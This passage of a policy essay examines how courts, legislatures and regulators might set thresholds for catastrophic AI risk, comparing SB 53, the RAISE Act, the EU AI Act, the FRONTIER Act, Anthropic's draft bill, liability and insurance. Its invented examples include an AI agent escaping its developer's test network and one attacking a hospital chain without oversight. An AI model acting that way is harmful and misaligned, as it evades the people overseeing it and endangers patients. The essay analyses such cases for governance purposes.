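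These thresholds don't settle how much risk is acceptable. Raman and colleagues define "substantial" only as greater than detectable, and their examples of more precise thresholds use placeholders such as "x%" instead of numbers. There is also no agreed scale for finding the point halfway to an expert.

Their advice about uncertainty is easier to apply. If the confidence interval for a model's uplift includes the threshold, evaluators should collect more data before concluding that the model is below it. If the threshold were a doubling, for example, the models in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial wouldn't pass, because the interval for their uplift included 2, even though the best estimate was lower. The regulator would then have to decide whether people could use the models during the next trial, which might take a year.

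Raman and colleagues also say that intolerable risks are absolute and that no benefit could justify them. This makes sense for an outcome such as a deadly pandemic but is less helpful for a probability, because almost any useful technology has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster. People who agree that a pandemic would be intolerable may still disagree about whether to accept a 1-in-a-billion chance of one.

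### Two Supreme Court cases

In the United States, courts may ultimately decide how much an agency needs to know before it acts. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene can cause leukaemia, and the agency assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless shown otherwise. However, most of its evidence came from workers exposed to much more than 10 parts per million.

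In 1980, the Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the Benzene case. Four justices interpreted the law as requiring the agency to find that workplaces posed a significant risk before regulating them. A fifth, William Rehnquist, voted against the limit for a different reason.

Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the leading opinion, said that a 1-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. These probabilities differ by a factor of a million, which leaves agencies a lot of room for judgment. Stevens added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". An agency didn't need scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists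 supported them.

The four dissenting justices reasonably worried that the decision would prevent the agency from protecting workers when scientists couldn't yet measure a danger. The agency did eventually estimate the risk, and in 1987 it adopted the same 1 part per million limit that the Court had rejected seven years earlier.

In 1983, the Court was more lenient. The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment, although no permanent store existed. The Court unanimously upheld this assumption in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The NRC had considered and disclosed the uncertainties, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that courts should generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

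The decisions are compatible because the Benzene case was about whether an agency had to make a finding of significant risk, while Baltimore Gas was about how closely a court should examine an agency's scientific predictions. Deference doesn't always favour caution, since in Baltimore Gas it protected an optimistic assumption.

Neither case involved AI, so applying them to AI is an inference. If Congress gave an agency power over AI in words like those of the workplace safety law, a court might require the agency to find a significant risk before it could restrict a model. It probably wouldn't be enough for the agency to say that the model could conceivably cause a catastrophe. An uplift trial might be enough if it were combined with a risk model whose assumptions had the support of respected scientists. *Baltimore Gas* suggests that judges would be reluctant to replace the agency's estimate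 with their own if the agency was open about the uncertainties. But they would decide for themselves what the law required, especially since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Congress could also write a law that didn't require a finding of significant risk.

### Three rules for unknown probabilities

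Even with clear legal authority, the regulator needs a way to make decisions when estimates of the probability of an attack vary widely. Suppose holding back a model for a year would cost $1 billion in lost benefits but prevent any attack the model might make possible. Such an attack would cost $500 billion, and analysts' estimates of its probability range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of the delay with the expected harm it would prevent. At the lowest estimate, the delay prevents $50 million of expected harm, so the regulator should release the model. At the highest, it prevents $5 billion, so the regulator should hold the model back. The two options are equally good if the chance is 1 in 500, so the regulator can concentrate on whether the true chance is likely to be above or below that. The method also counts the benefits people lose when a model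 is delayed, which are easy to overlook.

The main objection is that someone still has to choose a probability, and that choice may determine the answer. Averaging the estimates doesn't avoid this, because the result depends on which average is used. The ordinary average of the two extreme estimates is about 1 in 200, which favours delay, while the geometric average (the midpoint on a logarithmic scale) is 1 in 1,000, which favours release. In 1986, the NRC's advisers had a related fear that numerical cost-benefit analysis would become the main factor in safety decisions, when it should be only one part of a broader judgment.

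The economist Martin Weitzman argued in a 2009 paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, that when there is little data, analysts are unsure how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as its size increases. They should therefore give extreme outcomes more weight than they would if they knew the true rate, and those outcomes may dominate the calculation.

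Suppose a hypothetical model has a 1% chance each year of causing at least $1 billion of damage, and the probability falls tenfold each time the damage rises tenfold. Outcomes between $1 billion and $10 billion add about $23 million to the expected annual harm, and so does each tenfold range above that, such as $10 billion to $100 billion. The total keeps growing as the analyst includes larger outcomes.

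If the probability instead fell a hundredfold at each step, the contributions would be $18 million, $1.8 million, $180,000 and so on, and the total would never exceed $20 million. Both versions have the same 1% chance of at least $1 billion of damage. A regulator would need many decades of data to tell them apart, even though the total has a limit in only one of them.

Weitzman also assumed that each further loss hurts more as people become poorer. Under his assumptions, there is no upper limit to what society should pay to protect itself from the worst outcomes. The economist William Nordhaus objected that this result depends on particular assumptions, including that the loss of well-being grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. If analysts put a ceiling on the loss, the amount society should pay becomes finite, but it may then depend mainly on where they put the ceiling.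 Weitzman acknowledged that other dangers, such as pandemics and runaway computer systems, could raise the same problem, and society can't spend an unlimited amount on each. His argument is a good reason to check how much a cost-benefit analysis depends on its most extreme outcomes, but a regulator can't use it to work out how much to spend.

In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers a much simpler rule that requires no probabilities: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, delay loses $1 billion at worst and release loses $500 billion at worst, so under this rule the regulator should hold the model back.

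Sunstein thinks this is generally a terrible rule for regulation, because it would give the same answer even if the chance of an attack were 1 in a trillion, or if the delay cost $400 billion. But he thinks it can make sense when the worst outcome is catastrophic and officials can't assign probabilities at all. Even then, he is wary of using it if the precaution is very expensive or would mean giving up enormous benefits.

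The main objection to the rule is that caution can also have a catastrophic worst outcome. If the delayed model might have helped to stop a pandemic that costs $500 billion, the worst outcomes of delay and release are about equally bad, and the rule helps little in choosing between them. The rule also suits some AI risks better than others. Analysts can put at least a rough range on the probability of a ransom attack on a hospital, so a regulator would waste information by ignoring it. Loss of control is closer to the situation Sunstein has in mind, in which probabilities can't be estimated.

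If the delay cost $10 million instead of $1 billion, cost-benefit analysis would justify it even with the lowest estimate, and so would the other two approaches. The choice of rule matters mainly for expensive precautions, such as long delays or a ban on downloadable weights.

### Who should decide?

Developers currently make most of these decisions. Whenever a company releases a model, it accepts some risk on behalf of other people, whether or not it has estimated that risk. Developers have a reasonable claim to a role because they know their models best and can respond quickly to new test results. But they earn money from a release, while much of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

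For this reason, Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set risk thresholds. Governments may also have intelligence about attackers that companies lack. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds. A regulator can set thresholds fairly openly, as the NRC did with its safety goals. The NRC consulted technical advisers, tried out a draft policy for two years and published the commissioners' additional views.

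Expertise about reactors or AI models doesn't give officials special insight into how much danger other people should accept. In the Benzene case, Justice Rehnquist thought Congress had left the agency to choose between workers' lives and industry's costs, a choice that elected representatives should have made themselves. Legislators have a claim to make this decision because voters can remove them. But they may prefer to avoid it, as Congress did in 1954 when it left "adequate protection" undefined. The nuclear regulator didn't adopt numerical safety goals until 1986.

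One solution is for a legislature to decide how much risk is acceptable, a regulator to turn that decision into tests, and developers to supply the evidence. Elected officials would then make the main value judgment without having to evaluate models. They would still need to understand roughly what the numerical risk limits meant, and to revise them as the evidence changed.

No national legislature represents everyone at risk. People in other countries have no vote on a model's release, but they could be killed in an attack it made possible. Raman and colleagues point out that infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poorer one. A limit that seems reasonable to American or European voters may therefore expose people elsewhere to a risk they would have refused.

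## How do laws and bills define catastrophic risk?

A limit on AI risk has to specify both a severity and a probability, but US lawmakers have mostly specified only the severity. California and New York have each passed a law covering incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but neither law sets a numerical probability threshold.

These laws are new. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine their developers until August 2026. The federal bills of 2026 are only proposals.

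### From "mass casualties" to 50 people

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, described the models of concern as those that might make it much easier for non-experts to build biological or similar weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. It gave no figure for deaths or damage. Later American laws and bills cover much the same dangers.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that applied to "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill did not define "mass casualties". It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the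 public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protections, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The legislature based its next attempt, SB 53, on those recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two.

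### California's SB 53

The law's text, AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above one of the two figures. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

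Under California's SB 53, a model that helps someone make a weapon poses a catastrophic risk only if the weapon could cause harm above one of the statute's thresholds. Short summaries can make the law look broader than it is. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists help with weapons and loss of control alongside the casualty threshold, as if each were enough by itself.

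The list of conduct leaves a gap. If the criminals who attack the hospital chain use a model to find a weakness and write the code, but run the attack themselves, the attack might fall outside the definition even if more than 50 patients die. The law counts expert help from a model only with the four kinds of weapon, not with a cyberattack, and here the model does not act without human oversight. The same deaths would count if the criminals left an AI agent to run the attack by itself.

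The single-incident condition excludes harm that adds up gradually. Two unrelated attacks that injure 30 people each don't qualify, and neither do a million small frauds. Most of the $67.9 billion in added cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues estimated for one model came from simple attacks such as phishing, so perhaps almost none of it would count. The law also doesn't define "incident", so if one malicious program spread to 500 hospitals over a month, lawyers could argue about whether that was one incident or 500.

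"Materially contribute" is arguably looser than the "but for" test that Koessler and colleagues start from, because a model could contribute a great deal to an attack that the criminals would eventually have managed without it.

The definition also excludes risk from information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This roughly tests marginal risk, measured against what people could get without foundation models. The names of four dangerous viruses wouldn't count because they are on Wikipedia, but a laboratory protocol that people could otherwise get only from a rival's model would, so developers can't use each other's models to justify an exclusion. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't contribute materially.

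SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary of the risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

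The law sets no level of risk above which a developer is prohibited from releasing a model. The developer chooses its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes a justification within 30 days. It must follow its published framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

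From January 2027, a California state department will recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. It must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so California will regularly reconsider its compute threshold but not the figure of 50 people or the words "foreseeable and material".

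### New York before and after its amendments

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version used the term "critical harm", which the *Guide to the RAISE Act* summarises as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage.

The first version also required a stricter causal link. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. This is the closest either state came to writing a probability into its definition, but "probable" described how a developer's conduct related to a particular harm and did not specify what chance of a catastrophe the public should accept.

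The amendments replaced this definition with California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also changed which models the law covers. The original version covered only models that met a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and whose computing cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version follows California's rule.

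New York's amendments lowered the law's casualty figure from 100 to just over 50. A lower figure makes a law stricter only if reaching it has consequences, and the amendments weakened the law in other ways. The first version prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and the amended version has no such prohibition. JD Supra reported that the state also planned to cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

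### How likely is "foreseeable and material"?

In ordinary legal usage, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated it, even if it was unlikely. For example, a hotel fire is foreseeable, which is why hotels have alarms, even though few hotels burn down in any given year.

"Material" usually means important enough to affect a decision. American securities law offers one way to apply the word to uncertain events. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court considered when a possible merger was important enough that a company could not mislead investors about it, and weighed both the merger's probability and its size. A court that read SB 53 the same way would treat a smaller chance as material when the possible harm was greater. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 might be material for an attack that could kill a million people but not for one that could kill 51.

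That would be a sensible reading, but neither state's law requires it. Even if courts adopted it, developers would not know how large a risk had to be to count as material. Two companies, both acting reasonably and in good faith, might disagree about whether a 1-in-5,000 chance of 100 deaths was material.

There is a fair argument for defining the limit in words rather than as a number. If a law set the limit at 1 in 10,000, a company could choose an estimation method that gave 1 in 20,000, and a regulator would struggle to prove it wrong. When the limit is in words, a court can consider everything the company knew. But a court usually does this after something has gone wrong, while the developer has to decide before the release.

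### "Systemic risk" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives no figure for deaths or damage, but it defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It defines "systemic risk" as risk from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products that other companies build on a model.

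The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk is much broader than the American definitions of catastrophic risk. It doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so a million small frauds could together qualify. It also includes violations of rights, which the American laws leave out. A model above 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can try to persuade the Commission that it does not.

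Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter requires developers to examine four risks for every model above the threshold: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks. For each risk, a developer collects evidence, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and then estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, but a developer can also comply without using numbers, by giving a single word, such as "moderate", or a pair of labels, such as "unlikely" and "high impact".

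The code also requires developers to decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Developers have to explain why their tiers keep the risk acceptable and leave a margin for error. They may continue to develop, release or use the model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

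SB 53 has no equivalent of this last rule, so the EU's code has more force. However, the developer still chooses the standard. Two companies could estimate the same risk for similar models, and one could release its model while the other withheld its own, without either violating the code.

The code generally requires developers to use outside evaluators, but a developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it can't find anyone qualified. Developers also send their frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The Commission can demand more information, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

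These enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. The Commission has therefore had only four months in which it could penalise a developer for setting its tiers too high, and European courts have had almost no time to interpret "systemic risk". Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Governments have not agreed on an international limit either. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no common risk limit. The United States and China did not sign.

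### Weighing benefits against risks in the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad discussion draft called *The Great American AI Act*. In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the House. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

The bill has the same casualty and damage figures as California's law, the same single-incident condition, and the same words "foreseeable and material". But it adds cyber weapons to the kinds of weapon that a model might help with, which closes the gap in the hospital example. Even if the criminals ran the attack themselves, the model's help could count if that help was not publicly available.

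The FRONTIER Act also defines damage more narrowly than California's law, because it excludes losses in the value of shares. In California, "property" includes intangible property, so a developer might have to consider whether an incident could reduce the total value of a company's shares by $1 billion.

The bill's most important addition is a standard for how much risk is too much. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator, called an independent verification organisation, to assess whether they had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets this standard if its model's expected benefits outweigh the model's catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both.

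One way to apply this is to compare expected values. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion of benefits a year but might cause a catastrophe that costs $500 billion. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1%, the expected harm is $5 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected harm is $15 billion and it fails. The result depends on whether the true chance is above or below 2%, which current methods can't reliably determine.

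The bill therefore makes probability part of the test but provides neither a number nor a method for estimating it. Evaluators would propose their own benchmarks and metrics when they applied for a licence, and a new official in the Commerce Department would decide whether these were adequate. The official could also set minimum requirements for assessments and revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous. This might eventually produce a common standard, but until then two evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

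The compute threshold could cause a different problem because the official could raise it above 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, and most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were already below that level.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires only the risk to be imminent, not the disaster, so a model that gives terrorists a good chance of completing a weapon in two years arguably already qualifies. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

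The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers, such as transparency about catastrophic risk. Its sponsors aimed this provision at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. If Congress passed the bill, the federal definition would largely replace the state ones.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommended a federal law that would define catastrophic risk in line with California's law but set a lower compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company argued that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, which would go "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress".

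On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes when the government could block a model under the draft. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Officials would have to establish that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026).

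To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

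Critics also objected that evaluators would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim added that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could fill these gaps. But Hashim considered the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on the risks of automated AI research.

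Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft bill's risk figures were "pulled directly from existing standards in California law" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He stressed that the figures would not protect companies from liability or limit the government's other powers. He said the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but agreed that the threshold for using it should not be so high that officials could never meet it. He also said Anthropic would revise the draft's wording on state laws, and thought it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

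Cimino was right about where the figures came from, but California uses them to determine which risks a developer must assess and disclose, while the draft would use them to limit when the government can stop a model. A fairly high figure is less harmful in a disclosure law because developers can still study smaller risks voluntarily. In an emergency powers law, officials could not stop a model until they could prove that the harm would exceed the figure.

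The dispute over 50 people also drew attention away from the requirement in Anthropic's draft that the risk be imminent, which could matter more than the number of victims. Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that would help terrorists complete a biological weapon in 18 months. Blocking the release would be most useful now, since nobody can recall the weights later, but a court might well decide that an attack 18 months away is not imminent. The FRONTIER Act has the same figures but would let officials act first and defend the decision afterwards. Mowshowitz argues for that order because some AI disasters would be impossible to reverse.

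### An incident with 40 deaths and 20 serious injuries

To see how much the wording matters, suppose an AI agent acting without human oversight attacks a hospital chain. The attack kills 40 patients, seriously injures 20 and does $300 million of damage.

| Law or bill | Is the harm large enough? |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Unclear, because "mass casualties" has no number and the damage is below $500 million |
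| RAISE Act, first version | No, because 60 casualties is below 100 |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Yes, because 60 is more than 50 |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for the same reason |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes, but blocking the model would also require an imminent risk and a court order |
| EU AI Act | It has no figure, so the answer depends on the wider effects |

The American answers assume that deaths and serious injuries count together, which is the natural reading of "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The 40 deaths alone would not meet the threshold. SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", and if doctors decided that ten of the injuries were minor, the total would be exactly 50, one short of the threshold. The House's summary of the FRONTIER Act gives the threshold as "50+", which would include the incident, but the bill itself requires more than 50.

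The casualties alone also wouldn't meet these definitions, because all of the definitions concern a risk, which exists before anyone is hurt. After the attack, a court would have to decide whether the developer could have foreseen it and whether it had been likely enough to matter. The attack alone wouldn't settle these questions, since unlikely events sometimes happen.

The duty to report incidents has a much lower threshold. If the agent had escaped its developer's control, California's law would require a report after a single death or bodily injury, normally within 15 days. The EU's code requires developers to report a death linked to their model within ten days. These rules could give regulators the data on smaller incidents that Guha and colleagues wanted, and no one would have to decide whether 60 casualties count as a catastrophe.

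### What a severity figure can do

A numerical threshold for deaths or damage lets companies know which harms they have to plan for and keeps a law about catastrophes from covering every faulty product. Without a threshold, the law's scope can stay uncertain for years. In a critique of a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the framework's rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which the framework doesn't define. The Institute compares this with a 2022 law that requires companies to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled on a definition of the incidents companies had to report.

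A shared threshold also makes estimates easier to compare. If every developer estimated the yearly chance of an incident with more than 50 casualties, they would at least be estimating the same point on the exceedance curve. A regulator could then ask why one company's estimate was 100 times higher than another's. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires developers to publish that probability. Requiring this would be a modest change, although the first estimates would be unreliable.

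But a developer that reported only this point could make a small risk of a pandemic that kills ten million people look less important than a larger risk of an attack that seriously injures 51.

A severity figure also doesn't set the level of risk at which a company must stop. Suppose one developer estimates a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance that its new model will contribute to an attack with more than 50 casualties, and another estimates 1 in 20. Under SB 53, both could publish their assessments and release their models, as long as their own frameworks allowed it. Lowering the figure from 50 casualties to 10 would make both companies consider more kinds of attack, but the law still wouldn't specify what probability is too high.

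## Can governments act without measuring the risk first?

Lawmakers have put figures on the severity of a catastrophe but not on its probability. Some policies don't seem to need the probability. If an AI-assisted attack shuts down a hospital chain, for example, a court can add up the damage and order the developer to pay without knowing how likely the attack was.

### Making developers pay

In most American lawsuits over accidents, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil's summary of a longer article, explains why this is hard with AI. The victim would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and courts don't count deciding not to build or release the model as a reasonable precaution.

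Weil would use strict liability instead, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if the developer was careful. American courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Courts could treat unpredictable AI systems the same way, or a legislature could require them to.

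Under strict liability, a regulator doesn't have to decide in advance which models are too dangerous. Each developer estimates the damages it might have to pay for its model and decides how much to spend on safety. This still requires estimating the risk, but the developer has information that outsiders lack and loses money if its estimate is too low.

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. If a developer has $100 billion in assets and insurance, an attack that costs $200 billion and one that costs $20 trillion would both bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger one. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters for which compensation would not be feasible.

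Weil proposes making developers pay for those disasters before they happen, through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of the victim's compensation. A developer would owe these damages if it caused a smaller harm through conduct that could also have caused a catastrophe.

In an invented example, an AI agent escapes from a company's test network and does $40 million of damage to a hospital chain. Experts testify that the way the company ran its tests also created a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion attack on the power grid. The expected harm from that attack is $1 billion, which no court could collect afterwards. If running tests this way leads to a lawsuit over a smaller incident one time in five, the calculation is:

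punitive damages = uncollectable expected harm / chance of a lawsuit = $1 billion / 0.2 = $5 billion

A one-in-five chance of paying $5 billion is an expected cost of $1 billion, which matches the expected harm from the attack on the grid. This meets the goal in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, which is that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

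The calculation requires the probability that regulators lack. If the jury thinks the chance of the grid attack was 1 in 100,000, the punitive damages fall from $5 billion to $50 million. Jurors would hear expert witnesses and choose a figure within a reasonable range, but for AI catastrophes that range may be enormous. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that estimating a harm that never happened is very difficult, but replies that any policy on AI risk implies such an estimate. A court would also have an advantage over a regulator deciding before release, because it could investigate a real incident.

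The method also depends on near misses being fairly common. If only one catastrophe-prone developer in 100 ended up in court over a smaller incident, the damages in the example would have to be $100 billion, and the company might be unable to pay. In an online discussion of the proposal, Weil agreed that it would not work very well if companies expected near misses to be rare. Companies might also prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. To discourage this, Weil wants the formula to depend heavily on how much precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk, but someone would have to estimate that too.

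Existing law allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't happen. New legislation is therefore more likely than a court decision to allow such damages.

Liability in general has political support. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But few precedents show whether the developer or the user has to pay when an AI agent causes harm. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules in Europe, where a proposed AI Liability Directive never became law. *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) supports liability but objects to using it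 as an argument against regulation. That objection seems right for catastrophes, since the threat of a lawsuit is least effective at deterring the greatest harms.

### Putting an insurer's money at stake

Governments could also require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer has to estimate the risk. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, presents this as an improvement on the FRONTIER Act, under which developers would hire licensed evaluators. Weil expects developers to choose lenient evaluators, much as banks shopped for favorable ratings on their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer, however, would lose money on claims if it were too lenient, and would lose customers if it charged too much.

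The government would set a minimum amount of insurance cover and check that insurers could pay claims. It wouldn't itself need to judge any model. Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned down.

Insurers can set a price without a long record of past losses, as they did for early satellite launches and commercial nuclear reactors. For AI, Weil suggests basing the price on training compute, test results and how a developer releases its models. Insurers would charge more when the evidence was unclear, which would give developers a reason to be transparent. A major change, such as publishing a model's weights, would require a new assessment.

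Insurance depends on liability, because an insurer has nothing to pay if the developer doesn't owe anything for the harm it causes. For this reason, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned California's expert group in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance alone probably wouldn't make companies bear the costs of their risks.

Insurers have so far been reluctant to cover AI. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry, applied a standard nine-part test of insurability to generative AI, which failed three parts and had significant problems with five. Two of the failures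 were that insurers can't see how their customers use AI, and that a single fault in a popular model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once, whereas insurance works best when losses are independent.

Insurance cover is also small. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, and specialist insurers offer most customers no more than $25–50 million. By comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright dispute.

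This evidence mostly concerns everyday harms such as chatbot errors, and insurers might offer more if the law created a large, steady demand. Weil argues that developers have little reason to buy cover for losses that would bankrupt them anyway, so a voluntary market will always be too small. But if a law required $1 billion of cover and nobody would sell more than $300 million, developers would have to stop work or insure themselves through a subsidiary called a captive. CSIS points out that a captive only moves money within the company. The whole reason for requiring insurance was to have an outsider who would lose money on a bad estimate, and a captive doesn't provide one.

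Even a willing insurer would have little reason to price the worst disasters accurately. Suppose an insurer with $10 billion of capital covers a developer that creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm to society is $1 billion, but the insurer can't lose more than its $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million. A premium based on that loss would reflect 1% of the expected harm.

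Weil concedes this point and would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, with liability for false ones. Weil also argues that the precautions that reduce ordinary claims, such as stronger containment and protection against theft, would make catastrophes less likely. This is plausible for AI agents that escape their developer's control but less convincing for biological weapons, because a filter that blocks dangerous questions about viruses would prevent very few ordinary insurance claims.

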